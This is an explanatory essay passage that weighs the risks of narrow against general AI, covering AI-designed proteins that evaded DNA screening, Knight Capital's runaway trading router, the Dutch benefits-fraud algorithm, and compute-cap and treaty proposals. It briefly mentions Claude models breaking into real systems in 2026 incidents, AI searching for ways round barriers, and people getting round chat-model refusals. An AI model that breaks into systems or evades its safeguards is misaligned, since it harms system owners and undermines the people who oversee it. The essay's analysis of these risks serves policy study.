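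Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to check whether a customer is ordering the code for a known dangerous protein. A later study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), tested whether freely available AI design software could produce altered versions that the screening would miss. The design software generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, and the screening did not catch them reliably.

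The researchers then developed and distributed patches for the screening software. These greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to keep their original function, though they still missed a small fraction. No one is known to have exploited the gap before the patches came out. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) reports that the variants scientists later tested in the laboratory were not active enough to work as intended. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre pointed out that screening checks for known proteins of concern, and that predicting which newly invented proteins would be harmful is a significant future challenge.

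In one way, a narrow domain makes misuse easier. A chat model has learned about poisons and murderers, so its developer can train it to refuse some requests, though people sometimes get round the refusals. A molecule generator can't be trained this way because it has no concept of what a molecule is for. The same lack of knowledge prevents it from manipulating its supervisors, but it means that any safeguard has to be added outside the model, and usually there isn't one. Hanke and colleagues cite a survey of more than 1,100 biological AI models in which fewer than 1.5% had any safeguards against misuse. Many of the developers are academics with little money for safety work, and they often publish the weights, after which they can't withdraw the model or see who uses it.

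Hanke and colleagues also identify an advantage of narrow models. A general-purpose model can acquire dangerous abilities that nobody planned, but the developers of a specialised biological model usually know its purpose before they train it, so reviewers could weigh its risks and benefits in advance. They might recommend leaving sensitive data out of the training set, limiting access to approved researchers or, as a last resort, not building the model. Most biological models pose no substantial risk, so only a small fraction would need review.

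This seems a sensible way to take advantage of narrowness, though Hanke and colleagues admit it has weaknesses. Experts may disagree about which abilities to expect from a model. In universities, a project's lead scientist would have to ask for the review, and might not if it could delay the work or endanger its funding. The method also works less well for broad biological models, because their uses are harder to foresee.

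Specialised design software mostly helps people who already know a lot of science. General agents could change this, since Anthropic has shown that Claude can choose, install and run protein-design tools. Hanke and colleagues think that connecting biological models to AI agents and automated laboratories increases the danger. The risk of a narrow design model therefore depends partly on which general systems can operate it.

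### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Developers can test narrow software more thoroughly than a general model, which should make accidents less frequent. But the size of an accident depends on what the software controls and how fast it acts.

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. One of its programs, a router called SMARS, took customers' orders and sent them to exchanges, often as a series of smaller orders. It followed fixed instructions and learned nothing, so it was a very narrow system. On 1 August 2012 it received 212 small orders and, in about 45 minutes, made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill them.

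The US stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains the cause in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Years earlier, Knight had used a function called Power Peg, which sent out small orders until a counter showed they added up to what the customer wanted. Knight stopped using it but left the code on its servers, and later changes disabled the counter. New software then reused the signal that had switched Power Peg on.

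| When | What happened | What could have prevented the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stopped using Power Peg but kept the code | Deleting it |
| 2005 | Engineers moved the counter to another part of the program, so Power Peg could no longer tell when an order was complete | Testing Power Peg again |
| Late July 2012 | A technician installed the new software on seven of eight servers and missed the last one | A second technician to check the work |
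| 1 August, from 8:01 | An internal system sent staff 97 e-mails about an error described as "Power Peg disabled" | Treating the e-mails as an alarm |
| 1 August, from 9:30 | The market opened, and the eighth server began sending orders without stopping | An automatic limit on trading |
| During the next 45 minutes | Staff removed the new software from the other seven servers, which then activated Power Peg on those too | Instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system |

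Knight bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million per minute of trading. Its orders also moved share prices. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by over 10%.

The original mistake was clerical, but SMARS made about 1,500 trades a second. An employee who forgot to cross off completed orders might have sent a few dozen duplicates by hand before a colleague noticed, and the bottle factory that Wiener imagined in 1960 took months to ruin its owner. The SEC wrote that the speed of automated trading "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

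The router's connections mattered as much as its speed. It had direct access to the exchanges, and Knight had no check that compared the orders leaving the router with those coming in. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit triggered no automatic response. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

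More intelligence might even have helped. Any person can see that 212 small orders don't call for billions of dollars' worth of shares, but SMARS couldn't recognize this, just as MYCIN couldn't recognize that a cholera patient needs fluids. Still, a general model in charge of the router could make other mistakes just as fast, so this isn't a good argument for using one. The safeguards that Knight lacked were simple, much like the checks that Hong and colleagues later tested on AI agents, and they would have worked whatever kind of program sent the orders.

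### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

A narrow system can also do great harm while working as its operators intend. The Dutch tax office, which paid childcare allowances, used a risk-classification model to look for possible fraud. Clifford Chance (2022), a law firm, describes the model as a self-learning algorithm. From March 2016 at the latest until October 2018, the model used the applicant's nationality as an indicator. The national data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, ruled this unlawful and fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this and related violations. The office should have deleted its records of dual nationality in 2014, but it still held them for more than 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020).

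*Unprecedented injustice* (2020), a report by a parliamentary committee of the Dutch House of Representatives, describes how harsh laws and policies made the consequences for families severe. Under an "all or nothing" approach, a hypothetical family that could not account for €500 of a €10,000 allowance might have to repay the full €10,000. Officials also took action against whole groups of parents, knowing that some had done nothing wrong. Parents who officials decided had acted with malice or gross negligence could not repay in instalments.

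Thousands of families who had made minor errors, such as sending a document late, had to repay sums that sometimes reached tens of thousands of euros (Dutch News, 2023). Many were financially ruined, and the authorities removed hundreds of children from their homes (NL Times, *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"*, 2024). The cabinet resigned in January 2021. The number of people later compensated is not a reliable measure of the number harmed, because at least 20,000 of them were reportedly not real victims (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026).

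The algorithm was only partly to blame. In August 2013, civil servants were already warning that full repayment was a harsh penalty for parents who did not understand the rules. The 2020 committee blamed ministers, parliament, the tax office and the courts, but its remit excluded risk profiles based on nationality. A second inquiry examined the use of data, and its report, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), found that flaws in risk-based checks had made certain groups more likely to come under suspicion, violating their rights to privacy and equal treatment. Government bodies had also worsened the damage by sharing unsubstantiated risk scores with one another.

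A narrow domain did little to reduce this kind of harm and may have increased it. Although the model could not take money from anyone, officials did so under rules that allowed very little mercy. A model limited to the data on a form also can't detect that a parent has lost a receipt. A caseworker might find out by asking, but only with time to ask and permission to act on the answer.

Even a list can have similar effects. The tax administration kept a separate blacklist of people it suspected of fraud, often based on incorrect data, and was fined €3.7 million for it (European Data Protection Board, *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’*).

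The model's narrowness made the discrimination easier to prove. Investigators could identify one indicator and say roughly when the office had used it, which would be much harder with a general model that had read the whole file and written an opinion. But they published their findings in July 2020, nearly two years after the office had stopped using the indicator. Being able to audit a narrow model helps the people it scores only if someone audits it in time.

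### Whether such harms are limited and familiar

Someone could accept all these examples and still think that narrow systems call for no special concern. On this view, their harms are limited to their domains, and regulators already know how to deal with reckless brokers, discrimination and dangerous chemicals.

The Knight case supports the first part of this reply. Other traders got better or worse prices than they should have, but Knight itself bore the $460 million loss. The Dutch scandal did far more human damage and lasted for years, but neither system could resist being switched off. Knight's faulty trading ended within an hour, and the Dutch government could have stopped the harm at any time by changing its policy.

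The second part is much less convincing, because regulators were familiar with both problems and failed to prevent either. A US rule requiring brokers to control the risks of automated trading took effect in July 2011, more than a year before Knight's accident, and Knight's own compliance staff had concluded that the company met it. The SEC brought its first case under the rule only after the accident, with a penalty of $12 million (SEC 2013). In the Netherlands, the law already prohibited what the tax office did with nationality. The 2024 inquiry nevertheless warned that "It could happen again tomorrow". The data protection authority found that "very little has changed" in the government's use of discriminatory algorithms, according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). In August 2025 the authority was still asking the tax office for a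 plan to test its selection tools against privacy law, according to an official note, Belastingdienst's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025).

A pandemic would be a harder test of the claim that narrow systems are safer. Suppose somebody used a biological model to help make a virus more infectious. The model's domain would limit what it could design, but not how far the virus spread after leaving the laboratory. If each infected person infects two others, a single case leads to about a thousand new cases in the tenth round of infection and about a million in the twentieth. Switching off the model by then would not stop the spread. A chemical weapon or a toxic protein can kill many people but cannot copy itself, so the 2022 and 2025 studies are not direct evidence about this danger.

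Regulators have some relevant experience, because many institutions already review risky laboratory research before it starts. An attacker would also need skill, equipment and materials to turn a design into a working virus, and DNA screening adds another obstacle. These are good reasons to think that a biological model alone is unlikely to cause a pandemic. But Hanke and colleagues found no legally binding requirements anywhere, in universities or companies, that aim to reduce the misuse of such models.

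The Transformer article is right that a lack of general intelligence offers little reassurance about the few models that could help somebody make a pandemic virus. The reply is much stronger for software that forecasts storms or reads breast scans. Its worst mistakes can be terrible for the people affected, but the harm does not spread from person to person.

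## Proposals to permit narrow AI and restrict general AI

Several proposals would let developers keep building AI that forecasts storms or reads medical scans while governments stopped or slowed work on more general systems. Most would limit the computing power used to train a model, with exceptions for particular subjects, and few measure generality directly. They differ on biology, which one writer would exempt from a worldwide ban and others would monitor more closely than almost any other subject.

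### Limits on computing power

Regulators measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Training a language model takes roughly 6 FLOP per weight for each token it learns from. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and learned from about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

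Aguirre would cap the total computation behind any output of an AI system at 10^27 FLOP, and its speed at 10^20 FLOP per second, very roughly what 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do. Developers would have to report any total above 10^25 FLOP. The chips could enforce the limits, for instance by running only while a regulator keeps renewing their licence.

These caps are meant to prevent superintelligence. Aguirre accepts that they are probably too high to prevent AGI, and relies mainly on liability to do that. A company whose system was highly autonomous, general and capable would have to pay for the harm it caused, even if the company had not been careless. The ordinary rules would apply if the company showed that the system was weak, narrow or passive. A self-driving car would qualify as narrow, and a very capable general model that could do little by itself would qualify as passive.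 But Aguirre thinks an expert virology system should probably face stricter regulation even if it is both narrow and passive.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, which Karnofsky criticised, has a much stricter plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the US and China.

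| Training run | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Inspectors from the US and China must approve it first, and can examine the code and data |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training for a model older than the treaty | Banned |

The treaty's ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap and less than the compute used to train several models that anyone can already download. People could keep using existing models. Officials could exempt self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work they judged safe, and the treaty encourages research on specific applications such as drug discovery and climate modelling.

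It would also ban research that makes general models more capable or much cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but a limit on computing would not last long without this ban. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train now would take only 10^22 in a little over four years, and could then be trained without approval.

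### Exceptions for single subjects

In the TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. If he had complete freedom to write the law, he might make one exception, for AIs "trained solely to solve problems in biology and biotechnology", provided they were not trained on text from the internet or to the point where they started talking or planning. He would drop this exception immediately if it complicated matters. He later explained that he hoped such systems might help make people more intelligent, which could improve their chances of making AI safe.

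Yudkowsky's conditions would leave a system without knowledge of people or the ability to plan around them, so they are a sensible defence against loss of control. They do very little to prevent misuse, which is the main danger of biological models.

The physicist Max Tegmark, who worked on the pruning experiments with Michaud, argued in a 2024 essay, *The Hopium Wars*, that countries should go ahead at full speed with "tool AI". He defined this as AI that people can control and that helps them achieve specific goals. Companies could release only tools that met national safety standards, like those for medicines. Tegmark expected the US and China each to adopt such standards out of self-interest, since neither government wants its own companies to build something it can't control. Because this definition depends on control, a very broad model would qualify if its developer could show that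 people could reliably control it.

Tegmark and Aguirre help to lead the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Tens of thousands of people signed it. The statement, which Scher and colleagues quote, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports doing so. This restricts much less than the MIRI treaty, because developers could still build general systems below superintelligence. The statement also doesn't specify how to enforce the ban, and the treaty is one attempt to fill that gap.

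Microsoft proposed a voluntary restriction a month later. Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who by then headed Microsoft's AI division, announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence", systems that would exceed human ability while staying within limits and mostly keeping to one domain. A leading example was medical diagnosis, for which Microsoft had already built a system that solved about 85% of a set of difficult published cases, compared with about 20% for doctors working without colleagues or reference books. But the system did this narrow job by organising general language models, and got its best result with OpenAI's o3. Suleyman also wanted to give everyone an AI companion, which is hard to describe as a single domain.

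### The test in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act already sorts AI by generality. It defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission included language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, so generating language gives them a wider range of abilities than generating any other kind of output.

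The test is only a first indication of whether a model is general-purpose. The guidelines describe several hypothetical models that remain outside the category despite using 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold. A model that only plays chess or forecasts the weather fails the test because it doesn't produce language. A model that transcribes speech meets the test because it generates text, but the Commission would still exclude it if transcription were all it could do well. The same applies to a model that writes songs from a description. A model below the threshold can also count as general-purpose if it has an unusually wide range of skills.

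The Act allows general-purpose models, but their developers must document them for companies that build on them, follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. If a model's training used more than 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that it poses "systemic risk", and its developer must also test it for dangers, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give August 2026 as the date when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. The Act also has separate rules for risky uses such as medical devices, which apply to both narrow and general models.

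### American rules

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, required developers to report their safety tests to the government if a model's training took more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order therefore set a stricter threshold for one kind of narrow model than for general models, which is close to the opposite of Yudkowsky's exception. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

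California made generality a legal criterion again later that year. Its law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but only if they learned from broad data, were designed for "generality of output" and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. A specialised biological model of any size would seem to fall outside the law.

According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, the three main bills in Congress in December 2026 would each set up evaluations of frontier AI and let the government block dangerous models. These powers would depend on how advanced or dangerous a model is, not on how many subjects it covers. Breadth could still matter if it is part of the definition of "frontier", as it is in California.

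### Three imaginary models

The table applies four of these rules to a weather model, a protein-design model and a shop's chatbot that answers questions about returned goods. The chatbot runs on a general language model.

| | Weather model | Protein model | Returns assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Maps of wind and pressure | Protein sequences | Written answers |
| Training | 2 × 10^24 FLOP | 10 billion weights and 5 trillion tokens, or 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 200 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, or 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
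| EU guidelines | Not general-purpose | Not general-purpose | General-purpose, with presumed systemic risk |
| US order of 2023 | No report | Report required | No report |
| MIRI draft treaty | Banned unless officials exempt it | Needs approval and monitoring | Banned if new, usable if it already exists |
| Aguirre's plan | Allowed as narrow | Allowed as narrow, with stricter rules if it is expert in viruses | Allowed if passive, but the developer must report its computing |

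The weather model is the least worrying of the three, yet the MIRI treaty would ban it by default, because the treaty's computing limit applies whatever a model learns. Most narrow models would be small enough to avoid the ban. DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, used about a hundred-thousandth as much computing as GPT-4, according to Aguirre. That is around 2 × 10^20 FLOP, a fiftieth of the level at which the treaty's monitoring begins.

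The proposals differ most in how they treat the protein model. It has no information about people, which is a good reason not to restrict it if the worry is losing control of AI, but the risk of biological weapons is a good reason to inspect it. A single line between narrow and general AI cannot address both concerns well. It seems better to have one rule for broad, autonomous systems and another for the few narrow models that deal with dangerous subjects. Aguirre's plan comes closest to this.

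### Where generality begins

Critics object that no natural boundary separates narrow models from general ones. The legal commentary *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) points out that the guidelines never define "significant generality", so companies still have to study their models closely to find out whether the law applies. The Commission itself calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and ability, but chose it because developers can estimate it fairly easily.

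A limit can be useful even if it doesn't mark a natural boundary. Scher and colleagues cite a 1974 treaty in which the US and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Tests just above that limit differ little from tests just below it, but a number leaves less to argue about than a phrase like "very large".

The objection is much more serious for models that generate text than for weather models, whose outputs are plainly narrow. To show that a text model can do only one thing, somebody has to test it on everything else. OpenAI's protein model GPT-4b micro, for example, started as a small general model, and no simple inspection would reveal how much of its earlier knowledge survived. Developers who want the lighter rules for a language model should probably have to train it from scratch on narrow data, because it would then be easier to show that the model is narrow.

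Computing limits also go out of date. Better algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same amount of computing. Newer models also gain some of their ability by reasoning for longer when they answer, and a limit on training doesn't count that computing. Aguirre's speed limit partly addresses this. The MIRI treaty would let officials lower its thresholds, but each reduction would restrict a larger number of harmless models.

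### General models in narrow products

If narrow products get lighter rules, companies have a reason to present general models as narrow ones. The EU AI Act addresses this by regulating the model separately from the product, a distinction made in *Recital 97*. Its definition of a general-purpose model applies however a company puts the model on the market. The duties for the returns assistant's model therefore fall on the model's developer, even if shops use it only to discuss refunds. Relins and Birks wanted much the same rule for police software.

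Adapted models are harder to deal with. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, a law firm's summary of the guidelines, explains that a company that significantly modifies a general model becomes responsible for it as a new provider. The Commission assumes a change is significant when it takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. For the model behind the returns assistant, that threshold would be 6 × 10^24 FLOP, about twenty times the compute used to train GPT-3, and very few businesses would reach it.

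This rule spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but it is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. The fine-tuning that caused emergent misalignment in GPT-4o took only a tiny fraction of the computing used to train the original model. A modified model can be very different from the one its first developer tested without anyone new taking on the duties of a provider.

### Rivals who carry on

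A country that gives up general AI alone may fall behind. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the US stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between only the US and China might last a couple of years before somebody else reached the same point. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also argues that a pause would push the work to places it doesn't cover. One reader replied that this assumes, without argument, that international arms control is impossible.

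The reply is fair, since every detailed proposal for a ban depends on other countries joining. Whether countries could check on one another is partly a technical question. AI chips come from a short supply chain, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines needed to etch the most advanced ones. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips and could probably find one with 10,000, but would find it quite difficult to detect clusters of fewer than 100. Their treaty would require monitoring for any group of more than 16 H100 chips. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, and a developer using them would need about two years to reach the banned level of 10^24 FLOP.

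Exemptions for narrow AI make compliance harder to check, because a government could describe a secret general model as medical research. Inspectors who can see the training data should usually be able to tell the difference, since training on protein sequences does not produce a chat model. They would have more trouble with a medical model trained on millions of books and web pages so that doctors can ask it questions.

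Aguirre also questions whether winning the race would be worth much. If nobody can control a superintelligence, the US and China are only competing over which of them it overpowers first. A government that believed this would have less reason to cheat. But governments that expect to keep control, or that fear a rival will, have strong reason to continue, and they can point to large military and economic gains along the way. The race objection therefore seems decisive against one country stopping alone, but much weaker against an agreement with inspections. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

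### The benefits of general AI

Restraint would also delay some discoveries for a long time and prevent others. Aguirre thinks the loss would be surprisingly small, because scientists with good tools could do most of what people want from AGI. Cures would take longer, which Aguirre accepts as "a real cost". But people who wait can still have the benefits later, and they could not undo a catastrophe.

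That argument works better for humanity as a whole than for someone who is ill now. Suppose a delay lowers the chance of human extinction by *p*, that *N* people are alive, and that each year of delay costs *d* lives that only general AI could have saved. Counting only people alive today, a delay of *T* years saves more lives than it costs if

p × N > d × T

With *p* at 1% and eight billion people, the left side is 80 million. If *d* is 4 million lives a year, a delay of up to 20 years is worthwhile, but if *d* is 40 million, the limit is two years. These figures are invented, but they show why people who agree about the risk can still disagree about a pause.

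Some estimates of *d* are far too high. A reader commenting on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* on the forum GreaterWrong argued that if superintelligence is the only way to stop ageing, a 30-year ban would lead to between 1.9 and 3.8 billion deaths. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, or 1.8 billion over 30 years. Even the lower figure therefore assumes that AI would prevent every death from the first day.

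In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, a blog post from September 2026, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that slowing OpenAI and Anthropic would not stall AI progress in general. Many of the most impressive systems, such as the programs that play games, predict protein structures or drive cars, have very little to do with large language models. Newport does not believe that these companies can build superintelligence, but he wants governments to intervene because he thinks pursuing it has made the companies reckless.

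Newport is right about storm forecasting and several other fields, but the argument was stronger a few years ago, when language models mostly wrote text and specialised systems made the scientific discoveries. The mathematics results of 2026 are the best evidence that this has changed.

### AlphaFold and the mathematics of 2026

AlphaFold is still the best example of what a narrow system can do for science. Biologists had tried for half a century to predict a protein's shape from its sequence. AlphaFold largely solved the problem for single proteins, and DeepMind then released predictions for more than 200 million of them. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Building the system took very little computing power by later standards and did not require anything resembling an AGI.

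But AlphaFold solved one problem under unusually good conditions. The goal was clear, and laboratories had spent decades working out the roughly 170,000 protein structures it learned from. Most open questions in science have no comparable set of known answers to learn from.

In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. The company withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. In November it released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how quickly the work of multiplying two very large tables of numbers must grow with their size, is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected it to be 2. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been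 open since 1859, was made with AI and appeared the same month.

These results cover far more problems than AlphaFold did, and nobody had to build a separate system for each. Aguirre's claim that people would lose little without more general AI is therefore harder to accept than it was in March 2025.

The results are weaker evidence that mathematics needs a *general* system. A computer can check a formal proof, so a program can practise mathematics without knowing anything about people, somewhat as AlphaGo Zero practised Go. DeepMind's AlphaProof practised this way, and in 2024 it and a geometry program together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. However, a version of Google's general model Gemini had translated AlphaProof's practice problems into formal language. A larger system of this kind could perhaps have proved many of the 2026 results, but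 nobody has shown that it could, and general models have so far achieved much more.

The two achievements also differ in value. Biologists could use AlphaFold's predictions immediately, while the new theorem about matrices does not by itself make any computer faster. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that the real goal is understanding and that solving famous problems is only a proxy for it. On that view, a ten-year delay harms a mathematician waiting for a proof less than a patient waiting for a drug.

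A limit on new training would not take away what existing models can do. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, a former DeepMind researcher, who thought that models of GPT-4's generation could power 20 or 30 years of remarkable economic growth even if nobody trained a bigger one. Models have improved enormously since then, so a pause now would preserve much more than one in 2023 would have. Supporters of restraint can fairly cite this, but it is also awkward for them, because it means an earlier pause would have prevented the discoveries of 2026.

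### "AI as Normal Technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that utopian and dystopian forecasts both treat AI as something like a separate species. Both sides of the argument over restricting general AI often share this assumption. Narayanan and Kapoor instead compare AI with electricity and the internet, general-purpose technologies that changed society enormously while people remained in charge of them. They consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea.

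Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast depends on separating the invention of a method from its use. A new kind of model may appear suddenly, but companies have to turn it into products and people have to change how they work before it has much effect. They expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades. They think people will increasingly spend their working time controlling AI systems, and that this requires neither a technical breakthrough nor drastic laws. They recommend that governments try to reduce uncertainty about AI and make society more resilient. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, drastic measures to prevent superintelligence would make things worse and would probably lead to problems such as inequality.

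On this view, generality is a poor reason to restrict a model. Electricity is about as general as a technology can be, but governments regulate particular uses of it, such as wiring in houses.

The speed of the 2026 mathematics results does not refute this forecast, because Narayanan and Kapoor expected methods to improve faster than society could adopt them. The security incidents of that year are a better test of their claim about control. Claude models broke into real systems because people had set up the exercise badly, and ordinary precautions could have prevented this, which fits the idea of AI as a normal technology. Unlike electricity, however, an AI system can search for ways around a barrier.

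The dispute with MIRI is partly about which outcomes should guide policy. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they regard as the median outcome and do not assign probabilities to the alternatives. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a worldwide halt. Both groups could be right about the most likely outcome and still recommend opposite policies, so the decision depends heavily on how likely the worst outcomes are and how much would be lost under a ban if they never happened.
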